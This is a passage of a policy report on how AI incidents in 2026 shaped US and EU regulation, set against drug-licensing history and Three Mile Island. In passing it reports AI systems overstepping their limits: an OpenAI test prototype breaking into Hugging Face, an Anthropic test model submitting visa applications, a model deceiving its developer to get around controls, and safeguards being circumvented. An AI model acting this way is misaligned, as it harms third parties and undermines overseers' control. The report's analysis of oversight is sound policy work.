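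These pauses were a real burden. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. But a pause like this is very different from a halt, because OpenAI chose what to stop and when to restart, and its rivals could carry on. Anthropic once promised to stop training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control it, but it weakened that promise in February 2026.

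In July, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked for an option to slow down. The Rundown AI's *Pacing comes to the AI frontier* suggests that the signatories may not have had two weeks in mind. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more positive. She argued that pacing does not mean a fixed delay, and that companies should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, voluntarily or under compulsion. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports her view, warns that there is no guarantee OpenAI or Anthropic will take enough time, partly because of market pressure.

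### Why Congress passed nothing before the election

At first Congress seemed to react very quickly. On 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would set up testing of frontier models before deployment. Two days later, a group including the Republican representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

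There was no time to write either bill in response to the news. The core of the FRONTIER Act came from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that was then about seven weeks old. The draft was part of what Kingdon calls the policy stream, the proposals already in circulation when an event draws attention to a problem. The LessWrong essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject.

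The earlier draft suited the incident that followed in one respect, because its definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that, unlike some state laws, the definition left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The draft would also have broadly overridden state AI laws. Bullock considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed how it treated state laws.

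The AI Kill Switch Act, the House shutdown bill of July, came closest of any bill to responding to the break-in, but it had not become law by December. Its basic idea had some Republican support. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

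The calendar probably did much to stall the Kill Switch Act. The Senate was away until 14 September, by which time the break-in was nine weeks old and the midterm elections were seven weeks off. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The Act also had to compete for floor time. Members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing the leadership for a vote on theirs.

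The most important negotiation was in the Senate. On 10 September, Gold (2026) expected senators from both parties to introduce a safety bill as early as the following week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). But by early October, a bill from John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, still seemed far from a deal. This bill is probably the draft Stan described, which included a blocking power. Trump had rejected new regulation in September, which gave Republicans a good reason to wait.

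A kill switch would have done little in July. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, two days before anyone outside the company knew whose models were responsible. Homeland Security could not have ordered OpenAI to switch off a prototype it had never heard of. The power to order a shutdown would be more useful alongside a duty to report incidents quickly. The original FRONTIER Act included such a duty, but it had also stalled.

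Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed going much further. In early September they announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This report counts such a ban as a halt. The bill had no visible path through a Republican Congress, but it widened the range of policies under debate, since licensing looks moderate compared with a ban.

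Congress could still hold hearings, but the most heated ones were about chip exports. In the first week of December, members of both parties in the House and the Senate questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether the company's chips had reached China. More hearings are likely, but anger over chip exports is weak evidence of support for restricting American models.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

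On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The controls include protection against AI entering systems it should not, which is roughly what had happened at Hugging Face. At the same event, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

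Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". The accord let the president respond to a summer of alarming news without asking Congress for anything. It also let the companies show concern without accepting an inspector with veto power. Such an agreement can reduce the pressure for a law, and this one may have, although the bills that followed in November were stronger than those of July.

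To follow up the accord, the White House set up a task force it calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. On 15 October it adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

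The task force's first case was another event without a victim, in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems. But according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

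The accord had set no dates, so on 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on some. By 31 December each company should:

- form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models
- hire an external auditor
- publish a timetable for technical safety controls

By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no stated deadline for finishing their work (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Semafor called the accord "nonbinding" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

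The accord therefore gives the SI Force no legal power to require anything of a company. The Force can make requests, set deadlines and embarrass companies that miss them. Its threats carry some weight because its leaders hold other offices. A company that sells to the military has a commercial reason to answer a defence undersecretary. Companies also know that one letter was enough to take Anthropic's two newest models offline.

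### Do companies already need approval to release a model?

Some observers think that a kind of licensing already exists. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, mentions in passing that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The administration had disclaimed licensing six months earlier.

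A fair amount of evidence supports this. The leading companies have agreed to a framework for reviewing models before release. When Anthropic got its products back in June, it also promised to hand over future frontier models for testing. If reviewers objected to a model, the company would have to weigh the value of launching it against the risk of another letter, and most companies would probably wait.

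But OpenAI itself seems to have decided to delay Astra in August. A White House official said then that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan. Officials are not publicly known to have refused any model under the framework, but because the framework is secret, outsiders could not easily tell a private refusal from an ordinary delay.

In effect, companies need the government's goodwill but not its permission. The difference would matter most in a dispute. A company that released an unlicensed model under a licensing law would be breaking that law, whereas a company that ignored the review today could argue in court that the government had no power to stop it. The present system also depends heavily on the current president, whose successor could drop it without a vote. Developers that never joined the framework have made no commitments under it.

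### The election and three stronger bills

The Democrats won the midterm elections and will take control of Congress in January 2027. In the weeks before the vote, they had put forward many different plans for AI legislation, partly because they expected to have to write it. Some feared that Republicans would rush their own bill through before the old Congress ended, but this had not happened by early December.

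AI companies' money had helped their side less than people expected. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, had started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others. According to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, by October it reported no new donations for the quarter, and funds that favour AI safety had become a major force.

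Three bills were the main candidates for the new Congress. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the testing of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The bills differed mostly in who would do the testing and whether a company would have to wait for approval.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Senator Schiff (Democrat) | Representative Trahan (Democrat) |
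| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Release of a model | The commerce secretary may block it | The company needs prior approval | The government may block it |
| Response in this report's terms | Blocking power, plus emergency suspension | Licensing | Blocking power |

Only the MONITOR Act would create licensing in the strict sense. The revised FRONTIER Act is the loosest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest overall, even though it does not generally require prior approval. Under that bill, the government would test models before internal use and before release, and this testing could have caught a prototype like the one that broke into Hugging Face. Developers would also be liable when their models' unintended actions harmed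 others.

The SAFE AI Act is also the first bill to deal with the speed of AI development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, make a company set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the resources it puts into them. The center could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would be a partial halt for a company that plans to have AI build the next AI.

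The sponsors published an outline on 19 November, which Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office presented as bipartisan (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed by early December. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately after the bill passed, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, most of its requirements would not apply to companies until December 2028.

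None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, a big change from the Great American AI Act and the Senate draft, which both would have. Safety advocates like the change, but it makes the bills harder to pass, because industry and many Republicans mainly wanted a single national rule in return for regulation. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. The FRONTIER Act had several in July, but Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised version. Trahan says they are still talking.

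Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. Four months before the leak, Anthropic's chief executive had asked for a government power to block models. A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer a mild version once lawmakers start writing it, so support for a blocking power in principle is weak evidence of how the industry would treat any of these three bills.

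### What the European Union could do

The European Union did not need a new law, because its AI Act of 2024 already covered the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, their developers have had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. It can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

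That date fell twelve days after OpenAI's admission by coincidence, since legislators had set it two years earlier. Since then, Europe has had the kind of standing authority that Congress was still debating. But the act mainly governs models that companies put on the European market, and the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was never for sale. It is doubtful how far European officials could have controlled the prototype, though they had more control over GPT-5.6 Sol.

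### What was binding on 6 December 2026

| Measure | Did it bind frontier developers on 6 December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | No. It binds federal agencies and makes requests of companies |
| Commerce Department letter to Anthropic, 12 June | No longer. It was binding for about two weeks |
| OpenAI's training pauses | No. OpenAI could end them when it liked |
| Accord of 29 September and its deadlines | No |
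| SI Force's demand for incident reports | No legal duty, though ignoring it could be risky |
| Kill Switch, FRONTIER, MONITOR, SAFE and Sanders–Casar bills | No. Congress had passed none of them |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models on the European market, but it predates both events |

California's law on frontier models was also in force and older than Mythos. Every binding rule on the list therefore either came before the two events or had already lapsed.

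### Which causes mattered most?

Capability gains seem to have moved the White House more than any accident did. Mythos demonstrated what a model could do, and the June order followed within two months. The letter to Anthropic also responded to a demonstration, in which someone got around a model's safeguards. But when OpenAI's models broke into another company, the administration issued no comparable public order. This may be because OpenAI had already shut the prototype down, or because export controls fit a product with foreign users much better than a test that goes wrong inside a laboratory.

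Capability gains also changed the bills. In November a report suggested that AI had greatly sped up Anthropic's own AI development, and OpenAI published similar but less alarming evidence. Many people then feared that AI would soon be able to train its own successors without human help. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, released the same month, added this possibility as a new category of catastrophic risk, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

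The Hugging Face intrusion most clearly affected OpenAI, which named it as a reason for the first pause. Its effect on Congress is harder to judge. The July bills were largely ready before the intrusion, so it can only have made them more urgent. But the FRONTIER Act of July was mainly about audits and disclosure, while all three bills under consideration in December would let the government block a model. The events involving the German website, the federal websites and the visa applications happened in between. The move to stricter bills fits the finding of DeLeo and colleagues that policy windows tend to open after several events rather than one, though the election campaign at the time could also explain some of the change.

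Warnings from inside the companies probably affected what the proposals contained more than when they appeared. The July staff statement used the word "pacing", OpenAI used it in August to describe its own pause, and by December a House draft would have let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Insiders are also hard to dismiss as ignorant of the technology. But the statement came out in the same month as the break-in, so nobody can say whether OpenAI would have paused for either one alone. Several senior safety staff had left the company by August. In October it fired three employees, one of whom said they were dismissed for putting safety first, which OpenAI denies. These disputes kept the subject in the news, but no measure in the table can be traced to them.

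The election gave Democrats a reason to publish plans and will soon give them control of the committees and the floor, but it has not yet led to any binding rules. Trump stays in office until January 2029. Democrats would need many Republican votes to override his veto, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican supporter so far.

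## How did drug disasters lead to licensing?

In 1900 an American company could sell almost any medicine without asking the federal government. By 1963 it had to convince officials that a new drug was safe and effective before selling it. Congress made this change mainly through three laws, passed in 1902, 1938 and 1962, each after a disaster that harmed children. The deadliest of these disasters in the United States killed a little over a hundred people. Drug law is therefore the best precedent for the idea that a fairly small accident could lead to licensing, although in two of the three cases Congress had already begun work on the law before the disaster.

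### Horse serum and the first licences

In 1901 doctors treated diphtheria with an antitoxin made from horses' blood. Local establishments produced it without central controls, according to *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products*, a history from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). St. Louis got part of its supply from a horse named Jim. A city bacteriologist drew Jim's blood on 30 September, and the horse fell ill with tetanus two days later, according to US Deadly Events' *1901 — Oct 19-Nov 7, Tetanus tainted (horse blood) diphtheria antitoxin*. The city was supposed to destroy that batch of serum, but two officials released some of it anyway, and thirteen children died.

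Health officials needed little science to prove the cause. When a five-year-old girl died of tetanus in the city hospital, they learned that she had received the antitoxin, traced it to the horse and found that the horse had also had tetanus. Soon afterwards, nine children in New Jersey died from contaminated smallpox vaccine.

President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Biologics Control Act on 1 July 1902, about eight months after the St. Louis deaths. According to a University of Pittsburgh history, makers of vaccines and serums now had to show a federal laboratory that their products were pure, and later that they were potent. By 1907 the government had set standards and issued licences for smallpox and rabies vaccines and several antitoxins.

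Congress passed a licensing law after 22 deaths. Before the deaths there had been only talk of federal control, according to an FDA history. The signing attracted no publicity, which suggests that few powerful people objected. Established manufacturers may even have welcomed the law. The economic historian Marc Law explains that quality rules can help existing producers by making it more expensive for newcomers to compete.

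### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Ordinary drugs stayed outside this system. A 1906 law banned false labels and impure products but did not require anyone to test a drug before selling it. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug that cured streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981).

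The first bottles went out in early September. On 11 October the American Medical Association heard from doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, that patients were dying. Its laboratory identified the poison, and it warned the public by newspaper and radio. The FDA heard about the deaths on 14 October and sent nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the remaining stock. They recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. The six gallons or so that people drank killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, by the FDA historian Suzanne Junod (2018), puts the toll at 107 and reports an estimate that the full stock could have killed over 4,000.

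These deaths were unusually easy to attribute because all the victims had taken one company's product and died with the same symptoms of kidney failure, and a chemist could find the poison in the bottle.

But the FDA had almost no legal case, because selling an untested poison was not a crime. It could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the agency would have had no authority to recover it, and many more people would probably have died. The company paid a $26,000 fine, the largest ever under the 1906 law.

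Congress already had a bill to replace that law. Walter Campbell, the FDA's chief, had got permission to start drafting a replacement in early 1933, when his main worries included false advertising, cosmetics and patent medicines. His staff assembled an exhibit of harmful but legal products, which a reporter named the "American Chamber of Horrors". By 1937 the two sides had settled most of their arguments, but the bill was stuck.

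After the deaths, victims' mothers wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt, and women's organisations campaigned for the strongest possible law, according to the American Council on Science and Health. In November the Senate demanded a full account of the disaster. Drafters quickly added a section on the safety of new drugs to the bill, but it still nearly stalled again in the Senate. Junod tells a story, which she admits may not be true, that rumours of a film starring Shirley Temple as a poisoned child helped frighten one of the last opponents. Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, eight and a half months after the first reports from Tulsa.

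Under the new law, a company had to notify the FDA before selling a drug and send evidence that it was safe. If the agency did not object within a set period, normally 60 days, the company could start selling.

### The Cutter vaccine

The US federal government had been licensing vaccines for half a century by April 1955, when the country began its first commercial campaign against polio. The campaign used Jonas Salk's vaccine, which was supposed to contain only inactivated virus, but some doses from Cutter Laboratories, one of six approved manufacturers, contained live virus. According to *The Cutter Incident 1955*, doctors became suspicious partly because children were losing the use of the arm, which polio paralyses less often than the leg.

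Reports linking new polio cases to the vaccine were circulating by 25 April, and Cutter recalled it on 27 April. DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President about the Polio Vaccine Situation* estimates that the live virus infected 200,000 people, paralysed around 164 and killed 10. Other accounts put the number of paralysed children at 200. *The Cutter Incident* (Nathanson and Langmuir, 1963) attributed more than 250 cases of polio to Cutter's vaccine.

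The whole campaign stopped but resumed within weeks under stricter quality controls. That same year, officials expanded the small federal laboratory that supervised vaccines into a separate division, and they did not need a new licensing law. Time's *Cutter Verdict* reported that the official inquiry found no evidence that Cutter had deliberately cut corners. A court later made the company pay compensation even though it had not been negligent.

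Cutter's licence did not prevent the accident, but the licensing system made the response much faster. Demand for the vaccine also helps explain why the pause was so short, since parents were terrified of polio and a long halt would have left their children exposed to it. The AI equivalent would be an accident with a system that hospitals or businesses badly wanted back.

### Thalidomide and a bill about prices

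Thalidomide was a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957. Doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The drug stopped limbs from developing in the womb, and some babies were born with hands or feet attached directly to the trunk. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* puts the toll at more than 10,000 children in 46 countries.

The defect is normally so rare that a cluster of cases stood out. In late 1961 Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia independently connected the cases to the drug, and the German maker withdrew it that November.

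The drug had never gone on sale in the United States. The Merrell company had applied in 1960 to market it as Kevadon, and the FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, as one of her first. Clarke says in *50 Years Ago* that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug. Under the 1938 law, Kelsey had 60 days to object. She found the evidence incomplete and asked for more, and she asked again every 60 days, while Merrell's representatives visited her office and telephoned incessantly, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

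Kelsey was bothered that thalidomide put people to sleep but not animals, even in huge doses, because this meant it might act differently in different bodies. She did not know that it caused birth defects, but in earlier research she had seen drugs affect pregnant rabbits and their fetuses differently from other rabbits. Hooper and Henderson (2024), critics of the FDA, point out that Merrell withdrew the application itself and that the agency learned of the harm when the public did. That is a fair correction to the popular story, but Kelsey's delay still kept the drug off pharmacy shelves until the danger was known.

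Thalidomide reached Americans without approval because the 1938 law exempted drugs that companies were still testing, and almost nobody supervised the tests, as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes. Merrell used the exemption to send doctors millions of pills. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that about 20,000 Americans took them, including at least 207 pregnant women, 17 of whom later reported having babies with deformities. The true number of victims is uncertain. Hooper and Henderson count 12, while WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) describes several dozen Americans with similar defects, some of whom grew up without knowing the cause.

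Meanwhile Senator Estes Kefauver, a Democrat from Tennessee, was trying to change drug law for a different reason. In 1959 he began hearings on companies that charged very high prices for drugs that might not work. Industry lobbying had blocked his bill, according to Capital & Main. Then on 15 July 1962 The Washington Post published a front-page article by Morton Mintz about Kelsey, the FDA officer who had kept thalidomide off the market, along with her picture. That summer the American press also published photographs of European children with missing or shortened limbs. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August and signed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments on 10 October, 87 days after the article.

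When Mintz's article appeared, the drug had been off the German market for almost eight months, and Congress had not acted on the harm abroad. The article gave Americans a heroine, and readers could easily imagine their own children among the victims. The harm had already happened, and its new visibility in the United States made the difference.

The new law is best known for requiring companies to provide substantial evidence that a drug works. This had been Kefauver's concern, but it did not address the thalidomide disaster, because thalidomide did help people sleep. The law left out the price controls he wanted. Other parts were more relevant to the disaster, especially the requirement that companies send the FDA a detailed plan before testing a drug on people. The law also gave the agency more power over advertising and manufacturing.

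Before 1962 a company could sell a drug unless the FDA rejected it, but afterwards it needed the FDA's approval first, as *New Rules for New Drugs* explains. This may have been the most important change, because a drug now stayed off the market if officials did nothing.

| Period | What a company had to show before selling a new drug | If officials did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1906–1938 | Nothing | It could sell |
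| 1938–1962 | Safety | It could sell after the waiting period |
| After 1962 | Safety and efficacy | It could not sell |

In the terms used for AI bills, the 1938 law created a blocking power, and the 1962 law, passed after a second disaster, created licensing.

### Did the disasters cause the laws?

Historians disagree about how much the deaths contributed to regulation. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin examine the 1938 act. They begin with what the political scientist Lawrence Rothenberg calls the "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event angers the public and the outcry pushes politicians to regulate. Its main rival is capture theory, which holds that industries obtain the regulation that suits them. Carpenter and Sin observe that scholars now repeat the tragedy narrative as a commonplace, although it covers events as different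 as the publication of a novel about meatpacking, the sudden gas leak at Bhopal and the slow spread of birth defects from thalidomide.

The tragedy story also leaves out the role of officials. According to *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a Reason Foundation review, Carpenter's later book *Reputation and Power* documents how FDA staff exploited opportunities to expand the agency's influence. Campbell, for example, had wanted a new law for years, and when the elixir killed people he immediately told the public that the old law was to blame. *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal*, a book-length history of the 1938 act, also describes a five-year battle between interest groups.

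Campbell's statement reminded the public that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had caused many deaths and cases of blindness and was still doing so, and that a drug called cinchophen had killed people through liver damage. Congress had not passed the bill in response to either. Those victims were presumably harder to notice because they fell ill at different times in different places, whereas the elixir killed its victims within weeks. Deaths from untested drugs were therefore not enough on their own to get the bill passed, but officials had also failed for more than four years to get it passed without a sudden disaster.

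Junod thinks it is hard to say how long the act would have taken otherwise, or whether it would have passed at all. The Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act (S.2755 - H.R. 11611)* says more firmly that Congress would not have enacted the 1962 amendments without thalidomide. The FDA historian John Swann gives several causes. Both the FDA and its conservative critics have reasons to like the story that tragedies produced these laws, since the agency can use it to present its powers as lessons learned from deaths, and conservatives can use it to present them as products of panic.

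The disaster behind the 1938 law changed both its timing and its content. A law was already on its way, but the section on new drugs, which matters most for licensing, went into the bill only after the deaths. The disaster behind the 1962 law mainly affected its timing, and Kefauver's hearings had already shaped much of its content.

### How a waiting bill lowers the threshold

| Disaster | American toll | What already existed | Main response | Time taken |
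|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antitoxin and smallpox vaccine, 1901 | 22 deaths | Mostly talk | Licences for makers of vaccines and serums | About 8 months |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | 105 to 107 deaths | A stalled bill | Proof of safety before sale | 8½ months |
| Cutter vaccine, 1955 | 10 deaths, 164 to 200 people paralysed | Licensing | Recall, then stricter supervision | Days for the recall, weeks for new controls |
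| Thalidomide, 1962 | Probably 12 to a few dozen affected births | A stalled bill and the 1938 law | Approval, with proof of safety and efficacy | 87 days after the front-page article |

Having a bill ready does not guarantee that Congress will act quickly. Congress took as long in 1938 with a bill as it had in 1902 without one, although the 1938 act also covered food and cosmetics and had many more opponents. The stronger evidence that a ready bill matters comes from 1962, when Congress passed a major law after very little harm in the United States. Kefauver had already held the hearings and written the text, so he needed only something that would make his opponents afraid to keep blocking it. That takes much less harm than getting Congress to start work on a law from nothing.

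The small number of American births exaggerates the effect, because voters were also reacting to the thousands of children harmed abroad and to their own narrow escape. AI companies often release a model in many countries at once, so American officials will rarely be able to see a product fail elsewhere first.

Which law a disaster produces also depends partly on which bills are already pending. After an unsafe drug horrified Americans, Congress passed a law best known for requiring drugs to be effective. Congress now has a bill to license AI, the MONITOR Act, which Senator Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. An AI accident next year might therefore help to pass licensing even if licensing would not have prevented the accident. But it could equally help one of the milder bills, if that bill is closest to a vote.

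### Would approval work for AI models?

A frontier model resembles a drug in several ways that make licensing possible. A known company develops it at great expense and chooses when to release it, so an official could check it first. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies have a strong motive to obey the FDA because they cannot enter the market without its approval, whereas big technology firms can treat fines as a budget item. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, add that a drug company makes most of its profit from new products, so it wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next one. The same is probably true of AI companies, whose models go out of date within months.

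The comparison is weaker for the product the official would be approving. A molecule stays the same after approval, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that other people can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, which may change how dangerous it is. Drug regulators also know roughly where to look for harm. For example, they have decades of data on liver damage and can estimate how likely a drug is to cause it. Nobody has a comparable list of harms to check for in AI, and a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently afterwards.

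An AI disaster might make a weaker political case for licensing than the elixir did. A few simple experiments on animals would have shown that the elixir was poisonous, so it was easy to see why a law should require them. After an AI disaster, experts might disagree about whether any test would have caught the problem, and opponents of licensing would cite that disagreement.

AI models can also do harm before anyone sells them. A drug that fails in development usually goes unused, but the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, so approval before sale would have come too late. The nearest parallel is Merrell's distribution of untested pills, which Congress responded to in 1962 by regulating the tests themselves. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval might also be required for large training runs, which they think officials might detect from the amount of computing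 power used. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends seriously considering an approval system for frontier AI, but doing much of the groundwork first.

The Cato Institute (2026) objects instead that officials could use an approval power to punish companies they dislike. The fear is reasonable, but clear standards and court review would protect a company better than the current secret framework does, and the First Amendment may require both of a licensing office anyway. Kelsey could withstand Merrell because the law gave her a recognised reason to ask for more evidence. An AI official would need a similarly clear standard to resist pressure from a company or a president.

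## Why did Three Mile Island have such effects without deaths?

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, killed nobody, unlike the drug disasters that led to licensing. Even so, about 140,000 people fled, and the plant's undamaged reactor stayed shut until 1985. Reactors already needed licences, and the government stopped issuing them for new reactors for most of a year. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident, though many people blame it for ending reactor building in the United States.

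### Five days of confusion

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island's Unit 2 failed. The reactor shut itself down, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped as steam. The control room's instruments indicated that the valve was closed, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. The operators worried that there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency supply, and the core overheated. Years later, engineers discovered that about half of the core had melted.

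Very little radiation escaped. The two million or so people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray. In 1997 a group of researchers linked the accident to leukaemia and lung cancer, but a later study of 32,135 people who had lived within five miles found no consistent evidence of extra deaths.

People were frightened largely because the experts contradicted one another. Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004) gives the fullest account, and it is critical of the NRC although Walker was the agency's own historian. On Friday, NRC staff recommended an evacuation, and the governor, Dick Thornburgh, advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. On Saturday the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, said that people up to 20 miles away might have to go because a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might become explosive. On Sunday afternoon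 four commissioners near Washington agreed that everyone within two miles should leave, but Hendrie, who was at the plant, had just learned that the bubble contained no free oxygen and could not burn.

The governor's advice to leave applied to a few thousand people, but many times that number left. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days before the accident. The people who left feared an explosion that could not have happened. Nobody yet knew that the core had melted, and Walker points out that officials would have ordered a full evacuation if they had known it was melting.

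The suspense probably mattered as much as the danger. Americans followed the story for five days without knowing how it would end. By contrast, when the public learned that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had already stopped them.

### A pause that needed no new law

The NRC's strongest response was to suspend new construction permits and operating licences while it worked out what had gone wrong. The pause on operating licences lasted about ten months. Utilities expected to finish 38 new plants by the end of 1982, and none could start without a licence. The pause temporarily halted new reactors, but most of the 70 or so already running kept operating. Congress didn't have to pass a law to impose it, because existing law already barred a reactor from operating until the NRC approved it.

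President Carter set up a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician who ran Dartmouth College. The White House deliberately left out anyone with strong views for or against nuclear power. The Kemeny Commission reported at the end of October and blamed people more than equipment. It found that operators were poorly trained, and that the manufacturer and the NRC had failed to pass on a warning from 1977, when an operator at a reactor in Ohio stopped a similar sequence of events in time.

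The commission's twelve members, chosen for their open minds, also considered recommending a moratorium on new construction permits, which would have meant a longer halt. The proposal failed, but it came close to a majority even though the accident had killed no one.

Carter replied on 7 December that the country did not have "the luxury of abandoning nuclear power or imposing a lengthy moratorium". Oil prices had risen that year, and Americans had spent the summer worrying about petrol. But his advisers feared that a rival for the Democratic nomination would exploit opposition to nuclear power. Carter supported the NRC's pause, asked the commission to end it within six months, and replaced its chairman, Hendrie.

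The NRC then tightened its rules on operator training, control-room instruments and inspections. Its most disputed rule, announced in August 1980, barred it from licensing a new plant without a satisfactory emergency plan. Such a plan depended on state and local governments, and members of Congress had warned that they could block a plant by refusing to cooperate. That happened at Shoreham on Long Island, where the local utility spent more than $5 billion on a reactor it finished in the 1980s. The county and the state refused to take part in evacuation planning, and the plant never opened commercially.

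Unit 1, the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, was shut down for refuelling on the day of the accident, and the NRC kept it shut down. Residents opposed restarting it, a court briefly required the NRC to study their psychological stress, and investigators caught operators cheating in their exams. The reactor restarted in October 1985, ending the longest suspension that resulted from the accident.

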